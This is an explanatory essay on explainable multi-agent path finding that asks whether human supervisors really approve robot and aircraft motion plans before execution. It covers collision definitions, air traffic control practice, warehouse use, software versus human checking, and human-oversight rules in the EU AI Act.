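# Why automated motion plans for many robots need to be explainable to the people who approve them

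## What is a multi-robot motion plan, and what must a supervisor check?

A multi-robot motion plan is a set of timed paths, one for each machine moving through a shared space. Each path specifies where its machine should be at every moment from start to goal, and the plan works only if no two machines collide. Researchers call the machines agents, whether they are warehouse robots, drones or aircraft, and call the software that computes the paths a planner. *Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, lists warehouses, road traffic, railway scheduling, airport ground movements and air traffic control among the uses.

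In a parcel warehouse, a bad plan might cause no more than a dented robot and a delay. Where a collision could kill people or release dangerous material, a human supervisor may have to approve the plan before any agent moves. In *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding*, Almagor and Lahijanian (2020) asked how to convince such a supervisor that a plan is free of collisions, using air traffic control and hazardous-materials warehouses as examples. They proposed presenting the plan as a short series of pictures, where no two agents' paths touch within the same picture.

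### Paths and collisions on a grid

The simplest version of the planning problem is multi-agent path finding, or MAPF. The planner treats the floor as a grid of cells (more generally as a graph, a set of places with links between neighbours) and counts time in whole steps. In each step, an agent either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. A path lists the agent's cell at each step, from its start to its goal.

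Write a(t) for the cell of agent A at step t, and b(t) for the cell of agent B. The two agents collide if, at some step t, either of these holds:

- Same cell: a(t) = b(t).
- Swap: a(t + 1) = b(t) and b(t + 1) = a(t).

A corridor of four cells shows why the swap condition matters. Agent A passes through cells 1, 2, 3, 4 while agent B passes through 4, 3, 2, 1. They are never in the same cell at the same step, so a check of positions alone would pass the plan. But A moves from 2 to 3 in the same step that B moves from 3 to 2, and real robots would collide head-on. If the corridor had five cells, both agents would be in the middle cell at the same step, and the position check would detect the collision.

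The two conditions are common but not universal. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the field's terms in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* and found several definitions of a conflict in use. Some planners also forbid an agent to enter a cell in the same step that another agent leaves it, so one agent can't follow directly behind another. Most planners that search through possible paths allow this move.

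Researchers also differ about what happens when an agent reaches its goal. Most of the work that Stern and colleagues reviewed assumed that the agent stays parked there until everyone has arrived. Almagor and Lahijanian compared two paths only up to the end of the shorter one, so an agent in effect disappears on arrival. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022), in *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, used the same rule and noted that the alternative would not change their results significantly. The choice could matter a good deal to a supervisor, because a robot parked in an aisle blocks every agent that comes later. A plan can be free of collisions under the disappearing rule and still send a late agent into a parked one. Someone therefore has to decide which contacts count as collisions before anyone can confirm that a plan has none.

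### From grid cells to real vehicles

An agent in classical multi-agent path finding (MAPF) has no size or shape and moves at a constant speed. Multi-robot motion planning is the same problem in continuous space, where robots have bodies and limits on speed, turning and acceleration. *db-LaCAM* (Moldagalieva, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) points out that a car cannot turn on the spot, so a path with a sharp corner may work on a grid but be impossible for the car to follow.

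The definition of a collision changes too. Instead of checking whether two robots are in the same cell, Moldagalieva and colleagues require that the regions covered by any two robots' bodies share no point at any time step. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (Cao, 2026), which deals with mixed fleets of forklifts and other industrial vehicles, goes further and compares whole movements. It takes all the floor that a robot's body sweeps over during each movement, adds a safety margin, and counts a conflict wherever two such areas overlap. A long forklift turning within its own cell can hit a robot in the next cell, and neither grid condition would detect this.

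This realism makes planning slower. According to Cao, some grid planners handle tens of thousands of point-like agents within seconds. The continuous planner of Moldagalieva and colleagues needed 20 seconds for 50 robots, which was still an advance over the two earlier planners they compared it with, as both failed on the same case.

Continuous time also has no natural steps at which to check for collisions. *Multi-Robot Motions in Milliseconds* (Motes, Morales and Amato, 2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the program tests the robots' positions at many closely spaced moments but not in between. The result also depends on how the program represents each robot's shape. Motes and colleagues represented each robot as a set of spheres for speed, and about 3 per cent of their results differed from those of a standard checker that used more detailed shapes. "Collision-free" therefore always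 means collision-free in some model of the robots, and the grid is the crudest of these models.

### What planners minimise

Many different plans can bring the same agents to the same goals without a collision, so a planner needs a way to rank them. The two most common measures are the makespan, which is the time at which the last agent reaches its goal, and the sum of costs, which is the total of all the agents' arrival times. Suppose three agents arrive after 20, 25 and 60 steps under one plan, and after 50 steps each under another. The first plan has the lower sum of costs (105 against 150), but the second has the lower makespan (50 against 60), so the planner's choice depends on which measure it minimises.

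Stern and colleagues knew of no other measures in earlier work on classical MAPF, apart from some research on how many agents can arrive before a deadline. Where agents receive new tasks as soon as they finish old ones, as in most warehouses, planners usually maximise the number of completed tasks instead. None of these measures considers how easy a plan is to check. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2020) made the same observation about continuous planning in *MAPS-X*. Researchers there had aimed for short computing times, short paths and a small makespan, and the paper adds that ease of explanation often conflicts with such aims. For instance, a fast plan sends agents through the same doorway one right after another, which looks much like a crash on a drawing of the routes.

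### The size of the check

Confirming by brute force that a plan is safe requires comparing every pair of agents at every time step. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 agents make 435 pairs. Over 60 time steps, that comes to 26,100 position comparisons. Checking for swaps during the 59 moves between those steps adds another 25,665 comparisons.

| Agents | Pairs | Comparisons of position over 60 steps | Time at one comparison a second |
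|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 2,700 | 45 minutes |
| 30 | 435 | 26,100 | 7¼ hours |
| 100 | 4,950 | 297,000 | 3.4 days without a break |
| 800 | 319,600 | 19,176,000 | 222 days without a break |

On a grid, a program can check for collisions faster by entering each agent's cell in a table, one table per step, and looking for a cell with two entries. For 30 agents over 60 steps, this takes 1,800 entries instead of 26,100 comparisons. A patient person could do the same by hand, but would almost certainly make a mistake. The method also misses swaps, because they never put two agents in one cell at the same step.

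The number of pairs also explains why collisions become so likely among many robots. Motes and colleagues note that checks of robots against walls and shelves grow in proportion to the number of robots, while checks of robots against each other grow with its square. They generated 500 random joint motions for a group of robot arms sharing a workspace with no other obstacles. With four arms, 215 of the 500 motions were collision-free, compared with 48 for eight arms and 18 for sixteen. Few of the possible plans for many robots are safe, and a small change to one path can easily make a safe plan unsafe.

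A computer can handle all of this quickly. In another of their tests, two rows of mobile robots had to change places across an open floor. With 64 robots, which make 2,016 pairs, the fastest planner typically found a complete plan in about 0.9 seconds on a single workstation, and most of that time went to collision checks. Grid planners are similarly fast with far more robots. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) reports experiments with 100 to 800 robots on problems from the League of Robot Runners, a planning competition. At every step, the software has one second to assign tasks and choose collision-free moves. The map has only 819 free cells, so in the largest problem almost every cell holds a robot.

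A person cannot work at that speed, and advocates of human checking do not expect it. They want the planner to present its result in a form the supervisor can check without any pair-by-pair comparison.

### Safety, reasons and execution

A supervisor might want to know whether a plan is safe, why the planner chose it, and whether the robots will carry it out as planned. Each question requires different evidence, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

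*Explanation Generation for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Path Finding with Optimal Resource Utilization* (Bogatarkan and Erdem, 2020) describes a program that a warehouse engineer could ask why a robot is standing still or taking a long route. It accepts 14 types of question. To explain why a robot waits, the program adds a rule that forbids the wait and tries to solve the whole problem again. If it finds a solution, the engineer learns that the wait was unnecessary and sees an alternative plan. If it finds none, the program solves the problem once more, this time allowing strict rules to be broken at a penalty, and reports which ones it had to break. The engineer might then learn that without the wait the robot would collide with another. One question about four robots on a grid of 22 by 22 cells took 31 seconds to answer.

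*CE-MRS* (2024) extends this approach to task allocation, scheduling and motion planning. The user proposes a different solution, and the system explains in ordinary language why it did not choose it. Such answers can help an engineer improve a plan or understand its limits, but they are weak evidence of safety. An engineer who learns that one wait prevents one collision has learned about a single pair of robots, and a fleet of thirty has 434 other pairs.

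Execution is a separate concern because real robots do not keep to a timetable. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution*, explain that standard grid planners assume infinite acceleration and perfect execution, whereas robots take time to speed up and turn, their controllers vary, and messages arrive late. Tests of planners have often hidden this problem. *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution* (2025) criticizes most evaluation frameworks for leaving out both robot dynamics and variation in timing.

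But a delay need not cause a collision. A plan can include enough slack that any agent can run a set number of steps late without harm. According to Yan and colleagues, real deployments more commonly enforce the planned order in which agents pass each shared place, but not the planned times. If the plan sends A through a crossing before B, then B may enter only after A has reported that it is through, however late A is. Cao proves that this rule prevents both collisions and deadlocks, provided that the plan itself is sound and the system applies the rule to every pair of movements whose swept areas overlap.

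From here on, the main subject is how a supervisor can confirm that a plan is safe, meaning that no agents collide. Research on explaining plans had largely neglected this question. Kottinger and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that earlier studies mostly concerned a single agent and explained its plan by comparing it with alternatives. The supervisor confirms only that, under an agreed definition of a collision, no two agents collide as long as each keeps to its path and takes its turn at every shared place.

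## Do people approve plans before execution in air traffic control and hazardous-materials warehouses?

Researchers base their case for plans that people can check on the claim that, in air traffic control and hazardous-materials warehouses, a person already checks plans before they run. Their accounts of this practice conflict. In 2020, Almagor and Lahijanian wrote that planning in these settings "is not fully automatic" and that software only suggests a plan to a supervisor, who may act on it. In *MAPS-X*, Kottinger and colleagues wrote that the same settings rarely use planning software, "if at all", and that people either design the paths by hand or check a planner's output. By 2022, Kottinger and colleagues were calling it "the current practice" for a supervisor to verify a computed plan before it may run. A 2023 paper by Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian returned to the more pessimistic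 view, saying that planners are hard to use in air traffic control because "a human cannot validate the plans".

If supervisors already check computed plans, presenting the plans more clearly would make that job quicker and safer. If hardly anyone uses planners in these settings, nobody has that job yet, and a clear presentation could at most help make planners acceptable. The two 2020 papers cite no source for their versions, while the 2022 paper cites an article about aircraft taxiing at an airport.

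### The airport study cited as evidence

In *Agent-Based Distributed Planning and Coordination for Resilient Airport Surface Movement Operations*, Fines, Sharpanskykh and Vert (2020) simulated Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport, with software directing all taxiing aircraft. They wanted to know how well such a system would cope when the airport changes the runways in use, as Schiphol does about 14 times a day.

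The simulation has a small control program at every taxiway junction. At each time step, the program predicts when each approaching aircraft will pass and counts a conflict if two would pass within 15 seconds of each other. If their routes cross, the program slows the aircraft that is farther away. If they are heading towards each other on the same taxiway, slowing down would not help, so the program sends the farther one along another route. If one is following the other, the program does nothing, because the rear aircraft keeps its own distance.

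Fines and colleagues simulated the schedules of eight days in May 2016, with 6,852 flights, and compared the results with the real traffic that human controllers had managed on those days. No simulated aircraft collided. With the simplest version of the software, the average taxi time was 6.01 minutes, against 7.08 minutes in reality, while the average distance was nearly the same. Some of the time difference may come from the model, since the simulated aircraft always taxied as close to their top taxi speed as they could, and real crews often prefer to go slower.

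No supervisor approves a plan in the study by Fines and colleagues. In the current practice they describe, controllers direct the traffic themselves, with one controller responsible for the aircraft in each area. During a runway change, controllers often clear the old flow of traffic before starting on the new one, because handling both at once is too complex. The simulation has no human controller. Fines and colleagues suggest that the software's commands could reach flight crews through Follow-the-Greens, a planned system of taxiway lights that would show each crew its route and could flash to slow an aircraft down. There would be no finished plan to approve, because the junction programs change routes and speeds as they detect conflicts.

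The citation therefore supports only the weaker claim that people, not software, run ground traffic at airports today. Later work from the same university treats the human role as an open problem. In *Exploring Human-Automation Interactions in Next-Generation Airport Surface Movement Operations*, von der Burg and Sharpanskykh (2024) write that a fully automated system would still have to fit into a setting with human operators. Their companion article, *Modelling and Analysis of Autonomous Airport Surface Movement Operations*, links such automation to the long-term plans of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and of SESAR, Europe's research programme for air traffic management.

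### How controllers keep aircraft apart

Controllers also direct traffic in the air themselves. Each controller handles the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector. Each instruction, or clearance, tells a single aircraft, for example, to climb to a certain level or turn to a certain heading. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe the job as continuously monitoring positions, altitudes and trajectories, and resolving conflicts as they arise.

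A conflict here means much more than two aircraft in the same place. Controllers must keep every pair of aircraft apart by a minimum distance, either horizontally or vertically. In much of the airspace that airliners cruise in, a pair loses separation when both of these hold at the same moment:

- Horizontal distance < 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres).
- Vertical distance < 1,000 feet (about 300 metres).

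One aircraft may therefore fly directly over another, as long as it is at least 1,000 feet higher. The numbers depend on the airspace and the equipment:

- In US airspace between airports, the horizontal minimum is 5 miles below 60,000 feet and 10 miles from there up, according to PointSixtyFive's *5-5-4. Minima*, an online copy of the American rules.
- Near a radar antenna, positions are more precise. CFI Notebook's *Separation Standards*, a training page for pilots, gives 3 miles for aircraft within 40 miles of the antenna and 5 miles beyond that.
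- The vertical minimum is 1,000 feet below 29,000 feet and 2,000 feet above. IVAO's *IFR Separation without radar*, a training page from an online flight-simulation network, adds that many regions allow 1,000 feet all the way up to 41,000 feet.

The rules also change. In August 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued *Micro-EARTS 3 Mile Operations*, guidance for control centres that use a particular radar-tracking system. A related FAA notice lets those centres apply the 3-mile minimum up to about 23,000 feet. *Separation Standards*, an aviation safety reference page, explains that under the International Civil Aviation Organization's worldwide procedures, controllers may halve the vertical minimum in an emergency if they tell the crews.

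Until March 2026, aeroplanes and helicopters near busy US airports could also rely on visual separation, where someone keeps the aircraft apart by sight. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided on 29 January 2025, the FAA ended this practice, as AIN's *FAA Mandates Radar for Separation between Airplanes and Helicopters* (2026) reported. Controllers now have to use radar to keep aeroplanes and helicopters a set distance apart where helicopters cross arrival or departure paths.

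Controllers have little time to act once two aircraft are close. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each get 16 miles closer every minute, so they would cross a 5-mile gap in about 19 seconds. The controller has to see the problem several minutes earlier and give an instruction that takes effect before the gap falls below the minimum.

Software helps controllers spot conflicts by predicting where aircraft will be and warning of pairs that will come too close. The system in use when Hurter and colleagues wrote in 2024 highlights the aircraft involved but gives no information on how to resolve the conflict. The controller has to find the solution, so there is no computed plan to approve.

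Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that does give solutions. When another aircraft is dangerously close, it issues instructions to climb or descend, called "resolution advisories". With a collision less than a minute away, pilots follow these at once, without waiting for a controller or anyone else to approve them.

### One clearance at a time, or one plan for everyone

Clearances and approved plans both involve a person who takes responsibility for a movement, but the person has to know very different things in each case.

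Suppose a sector contains 20 aircraft and one asks to climb. The controller has to compare its new path with the paths of the other 19, and can dismiss most of them at a glance because those aircraft are far away or already past. To approve a single plan for all 20, the controller would have to check that all 190 pairs stay safely apart until the last aircraft leaves the sector. A mistaken clearance affects one aircraft at first, and the controller is already watching the screen and can correct it with another instruction, whereas a supervisor who approves a whole plan has to find its mistakes in advance.

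Aircraft positions become harder to predict the further ahead a plan reaches. EUROCONTROL's control centre at Maastricht in the Netherlands is developing an automated system that allows for this uncertainty. According to Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, the software must keep aircraft 5 miles apart at the present moment, 6 miles apart for positions one minute ahead and 8 miles apart for positions eight minutes ahead. A plan covering an hour would presumably need even larger margins, which would waste a good deal of airspace. Clearances avoid this because the controller can wait for better information before deciding.

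Air traffic has no natural starting point for a plan either. A supervisor can approve a warehouse plan before any robot moves, but aircraft enter and leave the Maastricht centre's airspace all day, so an approved plan would soon be missing some of the traffic. The centre handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025, with about 5,600 a day between June and September (EUROCONTROL, 2026).

The nearest thing to a joint plan in air traffic control is made before take-off. In June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a contract for software that coordinates flights before they depart, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Modern Skies* (2026). According to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the part of the software called SMART combines airline schedules with weather and airport capacity to predict traffic flows and possible conflicts. The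 FAA and the airlines then use this forecast to agree on routes and departure times, and the software updates the forecast through the day. FLYING, an aviation magazine, reported that the first use, planned for September 2026, would cover airspace from 24,000 feet up.

In air traffic control, people agree in advance on something like a plan for many aircraft, mainly to prevent congestion and delay. Their agreement does not certify that the aircraft will stay apart. According to FLYING, human controllers remain responsible for safety-critical decisions. If two flights with approved routes approach each other, a controller still has to separate them. A flaw in the agreed plan should therefore lead to extra work or a delay, whereas a flaw in the plans that Almagor and Lahijanian consider could lead directly to a crash.

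Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, the staff who plan and follow flights, were at first sceptical even of software that only advises them. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) quotes the airline's Bret Peyton, who says it took a while to convince them that the software was a decision-making aid and would not "make weird decisions". This is some support for the idea that people want to understand a computed plan before they rely on it, though it comes from airline offices and concerns an advisory tool.

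### Software that proposes clearances

Controllers may eventually get proposed solutions as well as warnings. European air traffic is growing, and according to SESAR JU's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), the control system has struggled to keep up with demand. The Maastricht centre is responding with ARGOS, the system for which Hendrickx listed the growing distances. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, ARGOS would find conflict-free solutions and propose the best ones to the controller, and under certain conditions, such as light traffic at night, it would carry them out itself.

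In its first role, ARGOS would come close to what the 2022 paper describes as current practice. Software would compute a solution involving several aircraft, and a controller would accept or reject it. But the scale would be much smaller, with each solution covering one conflict in one sector and perhaps three or four aircraft, and the controller could still intervene afterwards.

In its second role, nobody would approve the system's decisions. Hendrickx, who was head of air traffic control development at Maastricht, distinguishes three stages of automation. Tools first support a controller who still makes the decisions, then the system makes most decisions while operators monitor it, and finally the system runs without operators, supervised by a few engineers. Maastricht chose to start full automation early, in simple traffic only, and extend it from there. It wanted to avoid the middle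 stage because, as Hendrickx describes it, engineers have given too little thought to what operators need at that stage.

At least one major control centre considered having people supervise a machine's decisions and decided against it. Controllers would handle complex traffic with help from software, and the machine would handle routine traffic alone. The software would send clearances to aircraft by data link, and ground systems would use the data sent back by the aircraft to check whether the crew had entered the right values. A later requirement is for ARGOS to sort traffic into basic and non-basic cases, which would in effect let the software decide when a person takes part in a decision.

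None of this describes daily operations yet. Hendrickx's slides from 2023 show a prototype, version 2.19. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026) records a contract signed in July 2026 for a programmer on "ARGOS PROTO", which suggests the system was still a prototype three years later.

Slow software is probably not limiting the use of such tools. In *Solution space path planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) present a method that finds a conflict-free path for an aircraft in a Dutch sector in 3.2 milliseconds on average. Yet they write that, although many algorithms exist, the use of such methods in tactical control, the minute-by-minute work of separating aircraft, "remains limited". Their answer is to design algorithms that controllers can interpret and that satisfy the constraints controllers work under. Hurter and colleagues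 say the field has been slow to adopt artificial intelligence because lives are at stake.

This evidence fits the 2023 version of the claim better than the 2022 version. Planners have made little progress in air traffic control, and researchers in that field also think this is partly because people can't follow what the software is doing. But Zou and colleagues want a controller to be able to test a change to one aircraft's path and see the result immediately. That would help with clearances, though it would not require anyone to approve a complete plan for the sector.

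### Warehouses, ordinary and hazardous

In ordinary automated warehouses, software directs the robots, and people could hardly approve each plan. For *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) interviewed four experts who work with planners for warehouses, mines and computer games, and surveyed ten more by questionnaire. The two warehouse specialists described fleets of up to thousands of robots whose paths the software keeps recalculating while they move. Such systems use fast planners that find good but not optimal solutions, and there is no pause for a supervisor to study a plan.

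None of the experts described a supervisor who approves plans before they run. People intervene instead by changing the conditions under which the software plans. Developers adjust the costs that the planner assigns to different movements until the robots behave as expected. If a robot breaks down, an engineer on site may tell the planner to keep the others out of that area during the repair. The experts expected these developers and engineers to use explanations, along with the designers who decide where shelves and packing stations go. An engineer might ask why one corner is always congested, or a developer might ask why an agent took one path when another looked better.

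Brandao and colleagues noted that earlier research on explaining multi-agent plans, including the work of Almagor and Lahijanian, had concentrated on showing that a plan is feasible, while practitioners mostly wanted to understand congestion, delays and odd routes in very large systems. This is fairly strong evidence that proof of safety is not what users in ordinary warehouses are missing. It is weaker evidence about dangerous sites, because the interviewees' work did not cover air traffic control or hazardous materials. The mining expert did mention that the industry demands certain guarantees, which engineers often provide with formal methods (mathematical proofs about how the system can behave). So in mining, the demand for safety has led to machine-checked guarantees and not necessarily to a person inspecting each plan.

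The papers offer very little evidence that people approve robots' plans before execution in hazardous-materials warehouses. Almagor and Lahijanian describe no actual site, and the Schiphol study is not about warehouses. Neither paper gives a convincing example, which would need to name a fleet of robots that handles nuclear, chemical or explosive material and the procedure that specifies who authorises its movements.

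People may still approve whole plans before execution in some hazardous-materials warehouses, where the practice would be more suitable than in air traffic control. The building is closed, so the operator knows about every robot before work begins. The fleet may be small and the work infrequent. Most importantly, a robot can stand still while someone checks the plan, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. If a warehouse moved twelve drums of solvent once a day with four robots, a supervisor could reasonably spend ten minutes checking the plan. However, the method's suitability does not show that any warehouse uses it.

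The most recent version of the argument depends less on such facts. Almagor, Kottinger and Lahijanian (2024) write in the abstract of *Temporal segmentation in multi agent path finding with applications to explainability* that in many settings a plan, or a digest of it, goes to a "supervising entity", which may need it for confirmation before execution or for a report. The abstract mentions neither air traffic control nor hazardous materials. The "entity" could be a person in a control room, but it could also be a safety department or a client, and the robots need not wait while someone reads a report.

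This wording is easier to defend but less urgent than the original. A company that files pictures of its robots' plans for later review may find them useful even if no one's life depends on a quick decision. Anyone arguing for approval before execution in a dangerous setting can no longer just say that people already do it, and has to explain why they should when a program can check the same plan for collisions far faster.

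## Why have a person check what software can check?

Checking a finished plan for collisions is easy, even though finding a good plan for many agents is hard. A checking program needs only the paths, the map and a definition of a collision. It doesn't need to know how the planner found the plan, so a different company could write it, probably in a page or two of code. Engineers could test it on millions of plans with a collision hidden in each, and correct it until it caught them all. Nobody could test a supervisor that thoroughly, and supervisors also get tired and distracted. If collisions are the only worry, an independent program looks like a better checker than a person.

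Many planners already check for collisions as they plan. Kottinger and colleagues built theirs on conflict-based search, a standard method that first plans each agent's path ignoring the others. If agents A and B would then both be in cell v at step t, the program creates two versions of the problem, one in which A may not be in v at step t and one in which B may not. It finds a new path for the restricted agent in each version, checks for collisions again, and repeats this until a version has none.

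Even the pictures meant for the supervisor depend on a software check. To divide a plan into segments, a program follows all the paths forward in time and starts a new picture whenever one path touches another. If two agents were in the same cell at the same step, no division could separate them, and the program would fail. So if the pictures are valid, software has already established that no two agents ever occupy the same cell at once. Almagor and Lahijanian note that a computer can verify such a division in polynomial time, so the work stays manageable as plans get longer. They also accept that the user of an explanation may be a machine, and mention earlier research whose explanations were meant for "a computer with unlimited time".

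Advocates of a human check can reply that the program may have the same errors as the planner, that the supervisor may know facts missing from the model, that users will refuse plans they can't understand, or that someone has to be accountable.

### Errors that the planner and the checker share

An independent checker will catch unsafe plans caused by a bug in the planner's search, but if it uses the planner's model of the warehouse, it will miss those caused by errors in that model.

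Suppose the database gives a robot's width as 0.8 metres, and the planner sends two robots past each other along lines 1 metre apart, leaving a gap of 20 centimetres in the model. But today both robots are carrying pallets 1.2 metres wide, so the loads overlap by 20 centimetres and collide. Any checker that takes the robots' width from the same database will pass this plan.

Separate programmers can also make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) collected 27 programs that students had written independently to one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

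Checking by software does have this weakness, but so does a supervisor who checks pictures. The picture of the two robots shows two lines a metre apart that never touch, so the supervisor, like the software, approves the plan. Almagor and Lahijanian call their scheme sound, meaning that an explanation exists only if the plan has no collisions. That guarantee covers only the paths and map given to the program, and pictures can't extend it to a pallet or shelf missing from the database.

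A better remedy is to give the checker different data. A scanner at the loading point could measure each load, and a new laser scan of the floor could replace the stored map. A person with a tape measure could also take these measurements, but the benefit would come from the new data, not from a person reviewing the plan.

### What the supervisor knows and the model leaves out

A supervisor may know that a contractor is repairing a light in aisle 7 this morning, or that a drum leaked overnight and the floor is still slippery. Software can't account for these facts unless someone has entered them. This seems to be the best reason for having a person check the plan, since nobody can list in advance everything that might matter on a given day.

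It is a weaker reason for having that person look for collisions between agents. The supervisor who remembers the contractor needs to see that some robot will use aisle 7, and one map showing all the routes and the aisle names would show that, whether or not the routes crossed. The supervisor could also report the repair before planning starts, just as engineers report a broken-down robot, so that the planner avoids the aisle.

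Looking at the finished plan still has some value, because a route through aisle 7 may remind the supervisor of a repair that nobody reported. But this works only if the supervisor knows the site and has been there recently. A supervisor in a remote control room who has only the planner's own map would have no facts to add.

### Trust

Kottinger and colleagues call lack of trust a major barrier to using such planners where safety is critical. The designers of an algorithm can come to trust it by studying it and testing it exhaustively. Its users may not have that opportunity, but they don't have to trust the algorithm if they can check every plan.

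This is a good argument for giving users evidence, though the evidence need not be visual. A warehouse company could buy the planner from one supplier and the checker from another, and would then have to trust only the short checking program. People also don't always demand an explanation before they rely on a machine. Pilots obey their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, without one, relying instead on certification and training.

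Acceptance is also a poor measure of safety. People already tend to accept a machine's proposals too readily, and a clear picture could make a supervisor more confident in a plan that is unsafe for reasons the picture doesn't show. The reply works better as an argument about adoption. If supervisors would otherwise reject the planner and make more mistakes drawing routes by hand, pictures that persuade them to use it could improve safety even if no supervisor ever caught an error in one.

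### Someone to hold responsible

According to Kottinger and colleagues, people in heavily regulated settings must be able to trust an automated plan before they act on it, to maintain "legal and ethical accountability". A court can't punish planning software, and after a fatal accident the victims' families will want to know who decided the robots could move.

A company can make people accountable without asking anyone to inspect every plan. It can make one engineer responsible for the map and the robots' dimensions, another for the tests of the checker, and a manager for the decision to run the fleet. These people control the things that would most likely cause an accident.

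The person who approves each plan may control very little. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argued that after an accident with an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control, and that this protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples included the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

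A supervisor would be in much the same position if they had two minutes to approve a plan for 30 robots, with lorries waiting outside and no alternative plan. They would take responsibility for the plan by signing it, but they couldn't find an error in that time or realistically say no. Approvers have real control only if they have enough time, a source of information other than the planner, and the freedom to reject a plan without penalty. A company could test this by occasionally submitting a plan with a known fault. If supervisors approve those plans too, their approval exposes them to blame without improving safety.

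### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

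- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available for this;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output before the system acts on it, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A warehouse could probably comply with good monitoring screens, trained staff and a stop button. Pictures of each plan might help staff interpret the output, but the article does not require them.

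The article also doesn't specify how to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for "effective" oversight, and for how well overseers must understand a system's limitations, as an unsolved problem.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to any system. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I and their safety components. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

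Whether Article 14 applies directly to a robot or aircraft depends on which section of the AI Act's *Annex I* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the product's safety law. Article 14 applies directly if the law is in Section A, but if it is in Section B, lawmakers must instead add the Act's requirements to that industry's law. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, the category that covers most warehouse robots, from Section A to Section B.

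| Setting | Place in the Act | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots (machinery) | Annex I, Section B | No. Machinery rules must reflect it by 2 August 2028 |
| Equipment for explosive atmospheres | Annex I, Section A | Possibly, from 2 August 2028 |
| Drones | Annex I, Section B | No. Aviation rules must take it into account |
| Air traffic control | Named in neither annex | No. Aviation rules must take it into account |
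| Road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity | Annex III | Yes, for safety components, from 2 December 2027 |

The entry for road traffic and utilities is based on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which does not mention air traffic. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108* describes the separate arrangement for aviation. When the Commission writes detailed aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the requirements for high-risk systems "into account", which gives it more discretion than a direct duty would.

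The second row matters most here, because a store of solvents or explosives may need equipment built for explosive atmospheres. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the planner would also have to be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product would have to need a safety assessment by an outside body. A system that only improves efficiency has no "safety function", but it can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The draft's example is software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, where a fault could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, a planner used only to move drums faster could be a safety component if a faulty plan could make two robots crash and spill the drums.

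It is less clear whether a planner is an AI system at all. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, and conflict-based search seems to be one. But the guidelines exclude systems based on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves using a fixed scoring rule. Many grid planners search through paths in much the same way. The 2026 regulation includes a code for AI systems "based on search and optimisation", so its drafters evidently expected the Act to cover some of them. A planner that learns from data would fit the definition more clearly. A simple collision checker that applies fixed rules probably falls outside it, so a company could add one without taking on a second regulated AI system.

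Article 14 gives little support to the claim that the law requires people to approve motion plans. It may eventually require that someone in a hazardous-materials warehouse be able to understand and stop the robots.

### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI systems built from data that assist a person (Level 1) or work in a team with a person (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this framework to particular parts of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the framework would classify systems by how much authority they have and adjust the strictness of its requirements to their effect on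 safety.

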